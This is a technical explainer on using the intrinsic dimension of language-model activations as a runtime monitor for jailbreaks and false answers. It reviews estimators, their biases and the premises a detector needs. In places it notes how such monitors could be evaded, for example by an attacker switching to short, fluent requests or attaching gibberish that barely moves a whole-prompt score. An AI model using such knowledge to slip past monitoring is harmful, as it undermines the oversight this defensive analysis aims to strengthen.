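# Intrinsic dimension of transformer activations as a safety monitoring signal

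## What intrinsic dimension is and how it could warn of danger

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to specify where a point lies on the set. It is often far smaller than the number of coordinates in the raw data. The idea comes from statistics, where Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Olsen published an algorithm for estimating it in 1971, and researchers have since applied it to images and to the inner workings of neural networks. Over the past few years, several groups have computed it inside large language models. Some report that it shifts when a user submits a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model produce what it would otherwise refuse. Others report a shift when the model's answer is false. If those shifts are real and reliable, intrinsic dimension could warn of harmful output before the model writes it.

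### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token has a fixed starting vector, a long list of numbers, so "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's old vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. After a few layers, the two "banks" have different vectors because their contexts differ.

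An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that a layer holds for one token. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of the studies, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 coordinates. A prompt of 1,024 tokens therefore produces about 134 million numbers across all layers.

Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text. The model also computes the next token from this activation. For these reasons, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, use it to represent the whole text, as does much of the literature.

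### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

An activation with 4,096 coordinates has an ambient dimension of 4,096. The intrinsic dimension can be lower, as it is for a loosely rolled sheet of paper in a room. Locating an ink dot on the paper takes three numbers when measuring from the corner of the room, but only two when measuring along the edges of the sheet, even though it is rolled up. The paper's ambient dimension is therefore three and its intrinsic dimension is two. Mathematicians call a smooth surface like this a manifold. A manifold can have any number of dimensions, and it may curve, but it looks flat from close up.

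Principal component analysis, the standard method for counting straight directions, finds the flat subspace that captures the variation in the data. It assigns the rolled sheet three dimensions instead of two because the rolled sheet extends in all three directions. Most work on activations therefore uses estimators based on each point's nearest neighbours, since a curved sheet is nearly flat over such short distances.

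The answer also depends on the scale at which one measures. At distances smaller than the thickness of the paper, the sheet is a slab with three dimensions. At distances larger than the gap between one turn of the roll and the next, a dot's neighbours include dots on other turns, and the sheet again looks three-dimensional. From across the room, the roll looks like a stick, with one dimension. The answer is two only at distances between the thickness and the gap. Cheng and colleagues describe the same problem in real data, where noise hides the dimension at small scales and curvature can distort it at large ones.

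### A definition at a single point

There are several formal definitions of dimension. The one that matters most here is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show to be the target of the most common estimators. Let μ be the probability distribution that the points come from, and let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around a point x. Then μ(B(x, r)) is the chance that a randomly drawn point falls within distance r of x, and the pointwise dimension is

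d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r goes to zero.

For example, if points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, a ball of radius r away from the ends covers a length of 2r, so μ(B(x, r)) = 2r. The ratio is log(2r) / log r, which equals 1 + log 2 / log r. As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity, so the second term goes to zero and the limit is 1. On a disc of radius 1, a small ball covers an area of πr² out of a total of π, so μ(B(x, r)) = r² and the ratio is 2 log r / log r, which is 2. In general, if the chance of finding a point within distance r behaves like a constant times r to the power d, the limit is d, whatever the constant.

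The constant's effect fades slowly, though. On the line, the ratio is still 0.85 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.95 at a radius of one millionth. A related definition by Michael Houle avoids this problem, and *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a jailbreak detector. If F(r) is the chance of finding a point within distance r, Houle's dimension is the limit of r·F′(r) / F(r) as r goes to zero. This expression is the percentage by which F grows when the radius grows by one percent. It is exactly 1 at every small radius on the line, and exactly 2 on the disc. Whenever the limit exists, it equals the pointwise dimension. In practice nobody knows F, so estimators approximate its growth from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours. The result for one point is called its local intrinsic dimension.

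### Three clouds of activations

Intrinsic dimension is a property of a set of points, not of a single activation. There are three common ways to build such a set from a language model's activations.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) study token clouds, where each cloud is the activations of all the tokens in one prompt at one layer. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, cut each to its first 1,024 tokens and ran them through four models, so each text had 1,024 points at every layer. Each prompt has its own intrinsic dimension at each layer, which describes how its tokens spread out relative to one another.

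Cheng and colleagues build a last-token cloud instead. They ran 10,000 different 20-token sequences through a model and kept only the final token's activation from each, so each point represents a whole sequence. They repeated this on several samples from three collections of text, with five models. The cloud's intrinsic dimension can characterise a model or a body of text, but it cannot flag a suspicious prompt, because each prompt supplies only one of the 10,000 points.

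The remaining method also treats each text as one point, but gives each text its own score. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) compares the last-token activation of a new text with those of a fixed set of 15,000 reference texts, and estimates the local dimension from the 1,000 nearest. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) had earlier applied a similar method to a model's answers to questions, comparing the last-token activation of each answer with its 500 nearest neighbours among the answers to other questions in the same dataset.

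Domenichelli and colleagues caution that this method's score depends on the bank used as the reference population, as well as on the layer, the distance metric, the neighbourhood size and the estimator. The same prompt can look ordinary against a bank of chat messages and strange against a bank of encyclopedia articles. Yung and colleagues make a similar point about reference points in general. Their detector also compares a prompt with others, but it uses vectors from a small separate network that they trained to tell harmless datasets apart. Its score therefore describes the text and doesn't measure what the protected model does with it. They scored whole prompts because, when they tried individual tokens, the neighbourhoods often consisted of stop words such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning.

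### Why the choice of cloud matters

These three behave like different quantities. Viswanathan and colleagues report typical values near 10 for token clouds and near 40 for last-token clouds. Those figures are rough (Cheng and colleagues describe their own last-token values as of order 10), and they change with the estimator and the neighbourhood scale, which is the number of neighbours the estimator uses around each point. Shuffling the words reveals a sharper contrast.

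Shuffling a text keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar and meaning. Viswanathan and colleagues divided a 1,024-token prompt into equal blocks, from four large blocks down to single tokens, and put the blocks in random order. In the intact prompt, the dimension of the token cloud rises to a peak in the early to middle layers and then falls. Finer shuffling raised this peak. Averaged over all 2,244 texts, fully shuffled prompts also had a higher dimension than intact ones, and two other estimators also showed an increase. Cheng and colleagues had found the reverse for last-token clouds, where the middle-layer peak nearly disappeared with shuffled text and the dimension stayed low throughout.

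The two experiments used texts of different lengths, which might have explained the disagreement. To check, Viswanathan and colleagues cut a 20-token stretch from each of their 2,244 texts and used Llama to build last-token clouds from these stretches. Shuffling now lowered the peak. The model and source texts were the same, so the reversal seems to come from how the cloud is built.

This has a plausible explanation. The tokens of a coherent text share a subject, and the layers keep mixing context into each of them, so their activations vary together and fill relatively few directions. Shuffled tokens have less in common, so their activations fill more directions. Across many texts, however, a trained model extracts a good deal from each coherent sequence, such as its topic and grammar, so the final activations of 10,000 coherent sequences can differ in many ways. The model can extract less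 from shuffled text. Cheng and colleagues favour an account along these lines. Their evidence is that untrained models show no peak and that the peak in Pythia, a model whose training checkpoints are public, grows during training.

Viswanathan and colleagues' own explanation is harder to follow. They attribute the high dimension of last-token clouds to the weak overlap in meaning between different prompts, but they attribute the drop in dimension under shuffling to an even weaker overlap. Less shared meaning cannot both raise and lower the dimension without some further factor.

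A detector's threshold, or even the direction of the effect it looks for, does not carry over from one kind of point cloud to another. For example, some jailbreaks work by adding gibberish to a request. The shuffling results suggest that gibberish would raise the dimension of the prompt's own token cloud, while a collection of such prompts might well have a lower last-token dimension than a collection of ordinary ones. Neither experiment shows what happens to a single garbled prompt among a bank of normal texts.

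### The other "intrinsic dimension"

In machine learning, "intrinsic dimension" also has a second meaning, which concerns fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model on a particular task) rather than clouds of activations. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define it as the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a set accuracy, an idea they trace to Li and colleagues (2018) and Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021). To measure it, one freezes the model's original parameters, trains an update to them that is restricted to a space of d dimensions, and looks for the smallest d that reaches the set accuracy.

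The values are on a different scale. When Prasad and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, the figure ranged from 1.49 million, for solutions written as computer programs, to more than five billion, for bare answers with no reasoning. They got these numbers by training the model repeatedly with different parameter budgets. The quantity describes a model together with a task and its training data, and no one could compute it for each prompt as it arrives. Results about it, including the finding that lower values go with better generalisation, are not evidence about activations.

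### The case for a monitor

A runtime monitor checks a deployed model while it runs and flags suspicious inputs or behaviour. Activations are attractive to monitor because they exist before the model has produced any output, and there is good reason to think they carry the relevant information. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes small classifiers trained on hidden states and attention outputs from every layer of several model families, and concludes that jailbreak prompts leave patterns distinct enough to detect.

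Those classifiers work on the activations themselves. Intrinsic dimension is appealing because it is far more compact. For a 1,024-token prompt in Llama, it replaces 134 million numbers with 32, one for each layer, and each has a geometric interpretation. Viswanathan and colleagues used these 32 numbers as input to a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and report that it separates malicious prompts from benign ones with high accuracy. Computing the dimension requires no labelled examples of attacks, but training the classifier does.

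Researchers have proposed several reasons why attacks or false answers might change the dimension. Yung and colleagues expect jailbreaks to have a higher dimension because they push a prompt's vector into regions that ordinary text rarely visits. Yin and colleagues expected false answers to have a higher dimension because a false continuation mixes the statistics of a human-written question with those of machine-written text, while a true one stays closer to natural language. Viswanathan and colleagues link the dimension of a token cloud to the model's uncertainty about the next token, and suggest that malicious prompts put the model into a measurably different state. These hypotheses are reasonable, but all three are about text that is unusual or hard to predict. A dangerous request can be neither, as when someone asks for help with a poison in plain, fluent English.

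The argument for a dimension-based monitor therefore needs four premises:

1. The activations have a dimension at the scale at which the monitor measures it.
2. The estimator recovers that dimension from the points available.
3. Harmful inputs change the dimension because they are harmful.
4. The change persists in deployment.

None of these is safe to assume. Taken literally, the definition of pointwise dimension gives zero for any finite set of points, because once the ball is smaller than the gap to the nearest neighbour, its probability stops shrinking while log r keeps falling. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension is also zero for everything a language model can represent, because there are only countably many possible prompts. A monitor can at best measure dimension over some range of distances, and someone has to show that such a range exists. For the rolled sheet of paper,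 which has two dimensions, the range lies between the sheet's thickness and the gap in the roll.

Even if it does, the common estimators become accurate only as the amount of data grows without limit, and a prompt supplies only one point per token. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates do not track the true dimension of a network's activations, even in relative terms.

The link between intrinsic dimension and harm is open to doubt because many harmless factors also change intrinsic dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that the estimate for a last-token cloud changes with the number of different words the texts end on, and that the direction of the change depends on the neighbourhood scale. Viswanathan and colleagues ran their main detection test on prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, whereas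 many requests in deployment are only a sentence or two long.

A detector could work even if the first two premises were false. If some statistic of neighbour distances reliably separates attacks from ordinary prompts, it is useful even if it does not measure dimension. But we would lose the geometric explanation of why it works, and with it much of the reason to expect it to work on new models and new attacks. The third premise matters more. A score that really tracks length or odd wording will catch attacks only as long as they are long or oddly worded, and an attacker who learns this can send a short, fluent request instead.

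## How the estimators turn distances into a dimension

The number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. If r doubles, the count grows about twofold on a line and 1,024-fold in ten dimensions. Most of the estimators that researchers apply to activations solve this relationship for d.

The simplest way needs only two distances. Suppose that a point's fifth nearest neighbour lies at distance a and its tenth at distance b. Going from a to b doubles the count, so (b/a)ᵈ = 2, and taking logarithms gives

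d = log 2 / (log b − log a).

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes an estimator of this kind by Farahmand and colleagues, which compares a point's distances to its (k/2)th and kth nearest neighbours. The density of the points cancels out of the formula because it scales both neighbour counts by the same factor. High dimensions are hard to measure because the estimate then depends on small differences between nearly equal distances. Doubling the number of neighbours requires a radius 7.2 percent larger in ten dimensions, but only 1.7 percent larger in 40.

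### The maximum likelihood estimator

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances to all k nearest neighbours. From nearest to farthest, these distances are r₁, r₂, …, rₖ. The formula follows in four steps.

1. Draw a ball around the point that just reaches the k-th neighbour, so its radius is rₖ. The other k − 1 neighbours lie inside it.
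2. If points fall evenly throughout the ball, the chance that a given one of them lies within distance r of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, (r/rₖ)ᵈ.
3. The quantity log(rₖ/rᵢ) exceeds t exactly when rᵢ is smaller than rₖ·exp(−t). By step 2 this has probability exp(−dt), so the quantity follows an exponential distribution, whose average is 1/d.
4. Average the k − 1 logarithms and invert the result.

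This gives

d̂ = (k − 1) / [log(rₖ/r₁) + log(rₖ/r₂) + … + log(rₖ/rₖ₋₁)],

where the hat on d marks an estimate. The name comes from a general method in statistics, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Here the logarithm of that probability is (k − 1) log d, minus d times the sum of the log ratios, plus terms that do not involve d. Setting its derivative to zero gives the same formula.

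Levina and Bickel derived this slightly differently. They modelled the neighbours as a Poisson process, with points arriving at random as the ball grows. The arrival rate at radius r is n·f·V·d·rᵈ⁻¹, where n is the number of points in the sample, f is their density near the centre and V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius one. Since f is unknown, they maximised the likelihood over both d and f, and f drops out of the resulting formula for d.

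The formula can also be derived without assuming a manifold. *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2015) starts from Houle's definition of dimension as a growth rate and applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under broad conditions, the theory implies that the smallest distances from a point follow a power law. The MLE then coincides with the Hill estimator, a standard estimator of a power law's exponent. Interpreted this way, the estimate is a growth rate, which can exist whether or not the points lie on a surface. A detector may need only a growth rate, but that rate does not necessarily equal the number of independent coordinates.

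### A worked example

For example, a point's five nearest neighbours might lie at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking natural logarithms gives 0.336, 0.241, 0.154 and 0.074. Their average is 0.201, and its inverse, about 5.0, is the estimated dimension at that point.

Adding 1 to every distance gives 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The gaps between neighbours stay the same, but the ratios move closer to 1. The farthest neighbour was 40 percent farther away than the nearest, and is now only 20 percent farther. The four logarithms now average 0.111, and the estimate rises to about 9.0. Doubling every distance would not change the estimate, because all the ratios would stay the same.

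With the same gaps but distances from 10.0 to 10.4, the estimate is 41. A point far from all its neighbours can therefore get a high value even if the neighbours themselves fill only a few dimensions. A detector that compares a new prompt with a bank of reference texts can give an unusual prompt a high score simply because it is isolated. If jailbreaks land far from ordinary text, as Yung and colleagues expected, that alone could raise their scores.

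Published versions of the formula also differ in the number they divide by. Schulte and Rügamer average over k − 1, as above. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux average over k because they include the k-th neighbour's log ratio, which is always zero. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, give the k − 1 version and add that k − 2 removes the estimator's bias in large samples. For the distances from 1.0 to 1.4, the results are 5.0 with k − 1, 6.2 with k and 3.7 with k − 2. With the 500 neighbours that Yin and colleagues used, the choice changes the result by at most 0.4 percent. With small neighbourhoods, though, a threshold set using one version can't be used with another.

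The bias arises because the last step inverts a noisy average. If the average log ratio is 50 percent too small, the estimate doubles, but if it is 50 percent too large, the estimate falls by only a third. Overestimates are therefore larger than underestimates, so they do not cancel.

The same asymmetry matters when combining the estimates from many points. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later proposed the harmonic mean, which averages the inverses of the estimates and then inverts the result. For two points with estimates of 5.0 and 9.0, the ordinary mean is 7.0 and the harmonic mean is 6.4. Binnie and colleagues report a significant improvement from this change at small k, and *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2012) describes the harmonic mean as a remedy for bias.

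### TwoNN and GRIDE

With k = 2, the MLE at one point is 1 / log(r₂/r₁), which is far too noisy to use alone. In the worked example it gives 10.5, about twice the value from all five neighbours. TwoNN (Facco et al., 2017) avoids this noise by collecting the ratio ρ = r₂/r₁ from every point in the cloud and estimating one dimension from all the ratios.

By step 2 of the derivation, the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within distance r₁ of the centre, in a ball of radius r₂, is (r₁/r₂)ᵈ. It follows that the chance of a ratio no larger than ρ is

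F(ρ) = 1 − ρ⁻ᵈ, so that −log(1 − F(ρ)) = d·log ρ.

The second equation describes a straight line through the origin with slope d. To find the slope, one sorts the observed ratios, uses each ratio's rank to estimate F(ρ), and fits the line to a plot of −log(1 − F(ρ)) against log ρ. Binnie and colleagues note that Facco's group recommends discarding the largest ratios before fitting, since they are the noisiest. One can also estimate d without a plot by taking the harmonic mean of the MLE at k = 2, which is the number of points divided by the sum of log ρ. The two methods can give somewhat different results on a finite sample.

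TwoNN uses the smallest distances around each point, over which the surface curves little. But in noisy data these distances may mostly reflect noise, like the thickness of the paper in the rolled sheet. GRIDE, by Denti and colleagues (2022), therefore uses more distant neighbours. It computes the ratio ρ = b/a, where a is the distance to the n₁-th nearest neighbour and b is the distance to a farther one, usually the 2n₁-th. Setting n₁ to 1 gives the TwoNN ratio, and raising it moves the measurement to larger distances.

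The quantity ρ⁻ᵈ is the fraction of the larger ball's volume that the smaller ball fills. If points fall evenly, half of the neighbours should take up about half of the volume. More exactly, the fraction follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to n₁, which is symmetric around one half and becomes narrower as n₁ grows. GRIDE chooses the d that makes the observed ratios most probable, which means maximising

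N log d + (n₁ − 1) Σ log(ρᵈ − 1) − (2n₁ − 1) d Σ log ρ,

where the sums run over all N points in the cloud. For n₁ = 1 the middle term vanishes, and the maximum is N / Σ log ρ, the harmonic mean of the MLE at k = 2. For larger n₁ no simple formula exists, but the function is concave, so a computer can find the maximum reliably.

Raising k in the MLE also widens the scale, but noise in the smallest distances still affects the estimate, because an MLE with 64 neighbours includes the ratio of the 64th distance to the first. GRIDE with n₁ = 32 uses only the 32nd and 64th distances. For their language-model experiments, Schulte and Rügamer averaged six GRIDE estimates at every layer, from the ratio of the second distance to the first up to that of the 64th to the 32nd. Averaging smooths the curve across layers but hides any disagreement between scales, and such disagreement would be evidence that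 the cloud has no single dimension.

### Constant density and flatness

All of these formulas assume, as in step 2, that points fall evenly throughout a d-dimensional ball. This requires the density of points to be roughly constant within the neighbourhood and the surface to be nearly flat there. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux find that most existing estimators rely on this local flatness.

When either assumption fails, the formulas still return a number. For example, if points become sparser with distance from the centre, fewer of them lie near the edge of the ball than if they were evenly spread. The log ratios are then larger and the estimate is too low. Binnie and colleagues also identify problems with points near the edge of the surface, which lack neighbours on one side, and with correlated points. The derivation assumes that points are drawn independently, but the activations of a prompt's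 tokens are not independent, because later ones depend on earlier ones.

The formulas also don't limit the estimate to the dimension of the space around the points. For example, five points on a line at 1.0, −1.1, 1.2, −1.3 and 1.4 have the same distances from zero as those in the worked example, so the MLE at zero is 5.0, even though a line has one dimension. Five points drawn uniformly along a line are very unlikely to fall this way, and a larger sample would correct the estimate. But a user who sees only the 5.0 cannot tell an accident of sampling from a real five-dimensional neighbourhood.

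The number of neighbours, k, determines how far from a point the assumptions have to hold. TwoNN needs them to hold only as far as the second neighbour, while the method of Domenichelli and colleagues needs them to hold across one fifteenth of the reference bank. According to Binnie and colleagues, proofs that an estimator converges to the true dimension often require k to grow without limit while k divided by the sample size shrinks to zero. Each neighbourhood must therefore hold many points and still be tiny compared with the whole cloud, and a single prompt can hardly satisfy both conditions.

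### The method of moments and CurvaLID's formula

CurvaLID, the jailbreak detector by Yung and colleagues, uses another estimator, the method of moments. It replaces the average of logarithms with an average of distances. Let w be the distance to the farthest neighbour considered, and let μ now stand for the mean neighbour distance. If the chance of lying within distance r is (r/w)ᵈ, then the mean distance is

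μ = w·d / (d + 1), which gives d = μ / (w − μ).

On a line, the average neighbour lies halfway from the centre to the edge of the neighbourhood. On a sheet it lies two thirds of the way out, and in ten dimensions, ten elevenths. The estimator calculates the dimension from how close the neighbours lie to the edge on average.

For the distances 1.0 to 1.4, μ is 1.2 and w is 1.4, so the estimate is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6.0. This is close to the 6.2 that the MLE gives when it divides by k. Adding 1 to every distance raises μ to 2.2 but leaves w − μ at 0.2, so the estimate becomes 11. Both estimates include the farthest neighbour in the mean. Leaving that neighbour out gives 4.6 for the original distances.

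In the March 2025 version of their paper, Yung and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor, as k·μ / (w − μ), and define k as the number of nearest neighbours. The factor probably comes from a change in the meaning of k. Amsaleg and colleagues derive a whole family of estimators from the averages of powers of the distances. In their notation k is the power, so the k-th member of the family is

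d = k·μₖ / (wᵏ − μₖ),

where μₖ is the average of the distances after raising each to the power k. Setting k to 1 gives μ / (w − μ). The family recommends itself mainly at small powers, because Amsaleg and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate rises with k.

The formula in CurvaLID keeps the factor k but uses plain distances. With five neighbours, it gives 30 for the worked example instead of 6.0. Raising the distances to the fifth power would give 5.6.

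As long as k stays fixed, the extra factor multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of prompts. A threshold can absorb it, as can a classifier trained on the scores. But the scores are no longer dimensions and aren't comparable with values from the MLE or TwoNN. They also grow with k, so switching from 10 neighbours to 20 after setting a threshold would roughly double the scores, even if the local geometry looked the same at both scales.

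### Three estimators that use more than distances from one point

The tight-locality estimator (TLE) is meant for small neighbourhoods, with as few as 20 points. With 20 neighbours the MLE uses 19 distance ratios, all measured from the central point x. The neighbours also have distances to one another, which the MLE ignores. One could use these by treating each neighbour as a new centre, but a ball around an off-centre neighbour sticks out of the original neighbourhood, and the calculation would either miss points or bring in new ones from farther away. Amsaleg's group solved this in 2019 with an adjusted distance. Start a ball of radius zero at a neighbour y, and let it grow while its centre slides towards x, so that it ends up coinciding with the original neighbourhood of radius R. The adjusted distance D(y, z) is the ball's radius at the moment its surface reaches another neighbour z.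 Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux give it as

D(y, z) = √[(u·(x − y))² + R u·(z − y)] − u·(x − y), with u = R(z − y) / (R² − |x − y|²),

where the dot between two vectors stands for their inner product. TLE measures these distances from each neighbour y and also from its mirror image on the other side of x, which is 2x − y. It then averages the logarithms over all ordered pairs of different neighbours and inverts:

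d̂ = −2k(k − 1) / Σ [log(D(y, z)/R) + log(D(2x − y, z)/R)].

For 20 neighbours, the sum contains 760 logarithms, but they all come from the same 20 points, so they carry much less information than 760 independent measurements would. TLE also assumes that the local dimension is about the same at every neighbour as at x.

Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses angles instead of distance ratios. It rests on the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. In its simplest form, one finds the centroid of a point's k neighbours and draws a line from the centroid to each neighbour. Every pair of lines spans a triangle. Dividing its area by the area of a right-angled triangle with the same two sides gives the sine of the angle between them. ESS averages these sines, giving more weight to pairs with longer lines, since the directions of short lines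 depend heavily on the exact position of the centroid. For points spread evenly in a d-dimensional ball, the expected value is

s(d) = Γ(d/2)² / [Γ((d + 1)/2) · Γ((d − 1)/2)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The value is 0.64 in two dimensions, 0.79 in three and 0.95 in ten, and it approaches 1 as d grows. The estimate is the d whose expected value matches the observed average, with interpolation between whole numbers. Other versions use larger simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. Since the angles have their vertex at the centroid and not at the point itself, an isolated prompt does not get a high value merely for being far away. Its ESS describes the group of texts nearest to it. But the curve flattens quickly. Between 40 and 41 dimensions the expected value changes by only 0.0003.

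The participation ratio does not use neighbours at all. It uses the variances along the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

When the variance is equal in m directions and zero in all others, the ratio is exactly m. Unequal variances lower it. For example, a cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others has a participation ratio of just under 4, although it extends in 101 directions. The ratio therefore measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Like principal component analysis on the rolled sheet, it can also exceed the intrinsic dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, have a participation ratio of 2. The participation ratio needs no neighbourhood scale and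 doesn't assume that the points lie on a manifold. A low participation ratio and a low TwoNN estimate describe different properties of the data.

### One number per point or one per cloud

The MLE, the method of moments, TLE and ESS each give a value for every point, while TwoNN, GRIDE and the participation ratio give a single value for a whole cloud. This division is partly conventional, since one can average point values over a cloud or compute the participation ratio within a single neighbourhood. TwoNN also has a value at each point, but it is too noisy to be useful.

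This distinction determines which estimators suit which kind of monitor. A detector that compares one new text with a reference bank needs a value for that text alone, which is why Yin and colleagues chose the MLE to score individual answers. TwoNN would give one value for the whole bank, and adding one text to a bank of 15,000 would barely change it. When the cloud consists of a single prompt's tokens, both types of estimator can score the prompt.

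A single value for a token cloud can still hide a short attack. Suppose a 1,024-token text consists of a fluent prompt with 20 tokens of gibberish attached. TwoNN takes one ratio from each token, so only about 2 percent of the ratios come from the gibberish, and even a large change in them may hardly move the estimate. A pointwise estimator gives each of the 20 tokens its own value, but these values are much noisier.

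## How sample size, noise and curvature distort the estimate

The formulas assume many points, all lying exactly on a surface that is flat within each neighbourhood. With too few points, the estimate becomes erratic and, in high dimensions, too low. Noise makes the estimate too high, and curvature can raise or lower it.

Nobody knows the true dimension of a language model's activations, so researchers measure estimation errors on artificial shapes of known dimension. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 such shapes, drawing 100 random samples from each shape at each of two sample sizes, 500 and 2,000 points. Binnie and colleagues used a standard set of shapes with between 1 and 70 dimensions. They warn that settings tuned on such shapes frequently overfit, so an estimator that does well on a benchmark may do badly on new data.

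### Random error

Two samples from the same shape give different estimates. In TwoNN, each point contributes the logarithm of a distance ratio, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average of N independent draws has a relative error of 1/√N. TwoNN inverts this average to estimate d, which leaves the relative error about the same, so its standard error is about d/√N. The MLE at a single point averages k − 1 such logarithms, so its standard error is about d/√k.

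TwoNN's standard error is 10 percent of the estimate with 100 tokens and 3.2 percent with 1,000. Viswanathan and colleagues found values near 10 for token clouds, where the standard error would be 1.0 with 100 tokens and 0.3 with 1,000. For a 100-token prompt with a true dimension of 10, about one estimate in 20 will miss by more than two standard errors, falling below 8 or above 12.

The MLE at one point with k = 20 neighbours has a standard error of about 22 percent, or exactly 24 percent for the version that divides by k − 2. The 22 percent error amounts to 2.2 at a dimension of 10 and about 9 at a dimension of 40. With the 500 neighbours that Yin and colleagues used, the error falls to 4.5 percent.

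In the benchmark of Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, TwoNN estimates on a five-dimensional sphere had a standard deviation of 0.28 with 500 points and 0.14 with 2,000, while the TwoNN formula gives 0.22 and 0.11. Quadrupling the sample halved the standard deviation, as expected, but it was about a quarter larger than the formula's value at both sizes. One likely reason is that nearby points share some of their distances, so their ratios are not fully independent. The tokens of a prompt also depend on one another, which probably increases the discrepancy.

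Random error is a much bigger problem for a monitor than for a research study. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 harmful prompts with 1,000 harmless ones, each 100 tokens long with a dimension near 10, and random error is the only source of variation. The difference between the group averages would have a standard error of only 0.045, so a true difference of 0.2 would be easy to detect. But a monitor has to classify prompts one at a time, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.0, so a shift of 0.2 would be almost useless.

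### Underestimation in high dimensions

Averaging over many prompts reduces random error but not bias. In high dimensions the main bias is downwards, because even a point's nearest neighbours are far from it.

Suppose N points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. A smaller ball of radius r around the centre holds about N·rᵈ of them, so the centre's nearest neighbour lies at a distance of about N to the power −1/d. With 1,000 points, this distance is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.50 in ten and 0.84 in 40. Most points are also close to the edge, since half the volume of a 40-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 1.7 percent of its radius. The neighbourhoods of these points extend past the edge, where there are no points. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than rᵈ, and the estimate is too low. On a sphere, which has no edge, curvature has the same effect on large neighbourhoods.

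More data improves the estimate very slowly, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ times as many points. That is about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 40.

The table gives average estimates from Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux for spheres of radius 1. For the noisy samples, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. In the uneven samples, the points are concentrated in some regions of the sphere.

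| True dimension | Estimator | 500 points | 2,000 points | 500 points, noisy | 2,000 points, noisy | 2,000 points, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | TwoNN | 4.90 | 4.97 | 6.99 | 7.77 | 5.01 |
| 5 | MLE | 4.78 | 4.92 | 5.59 | 6.22 | 5.03 |
| 10 | TwoNN | 9.17 | 9.40 | 11.98 | 13.03 | 6.42 |
| 10 | MLE | 8.25 | 8.89 | 9.67 | 10.98 | 5.71 |
| 20 | TwoNN | 15.90 | 16.74 | 20.84 | 22.68 | 6.36 |
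| 20 | MLE | 13.54 | 15.12 | 16.37 | 19.00 | 5.66 |

Without noise, TwoNN and the MLE are both within 5 percent of the true value in five dimensions. In 20 dimensions with 500 points, TwoNN is 20 percent too low and the MLE is 32 percent too low. The TwoNN estimates in the 20-dimensional case had a standard deviation of 0.90, so their bias of 4.1 is more than four times the random error. The estimate also rises with the number of points, so a longer prompt can score higher than a shorter one even if the underlying geometry is the same.

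Schulte and Rügamer extended the comparison in a simulation to the much higher dimensions of modern neural networks and found that the bias of both estimators grows drastically with the true dimension. Many papers deal with this by calling their estimates lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer point out that comparing two lower bounds is informative only if the bias is consistent between them.

Small samples also limit what any method can detect. Binnie and colleagues note that N points always fit into a flat space of N − 1 dimensions, so the activations from a 20-token prompt can span at most 19 linear dimensions. They also cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that N points fit into about 8·log N / ε² dimensions with a relative error of at most ε in the distances between them. For 1,000 points and an error of 20 percent, that is about 1,400 dimensions. The lemma gives only an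 upper limit, but it implies that, for a fixed error, the number of points needed to detect a given dimension from these distances grows exponentially with that dimension.

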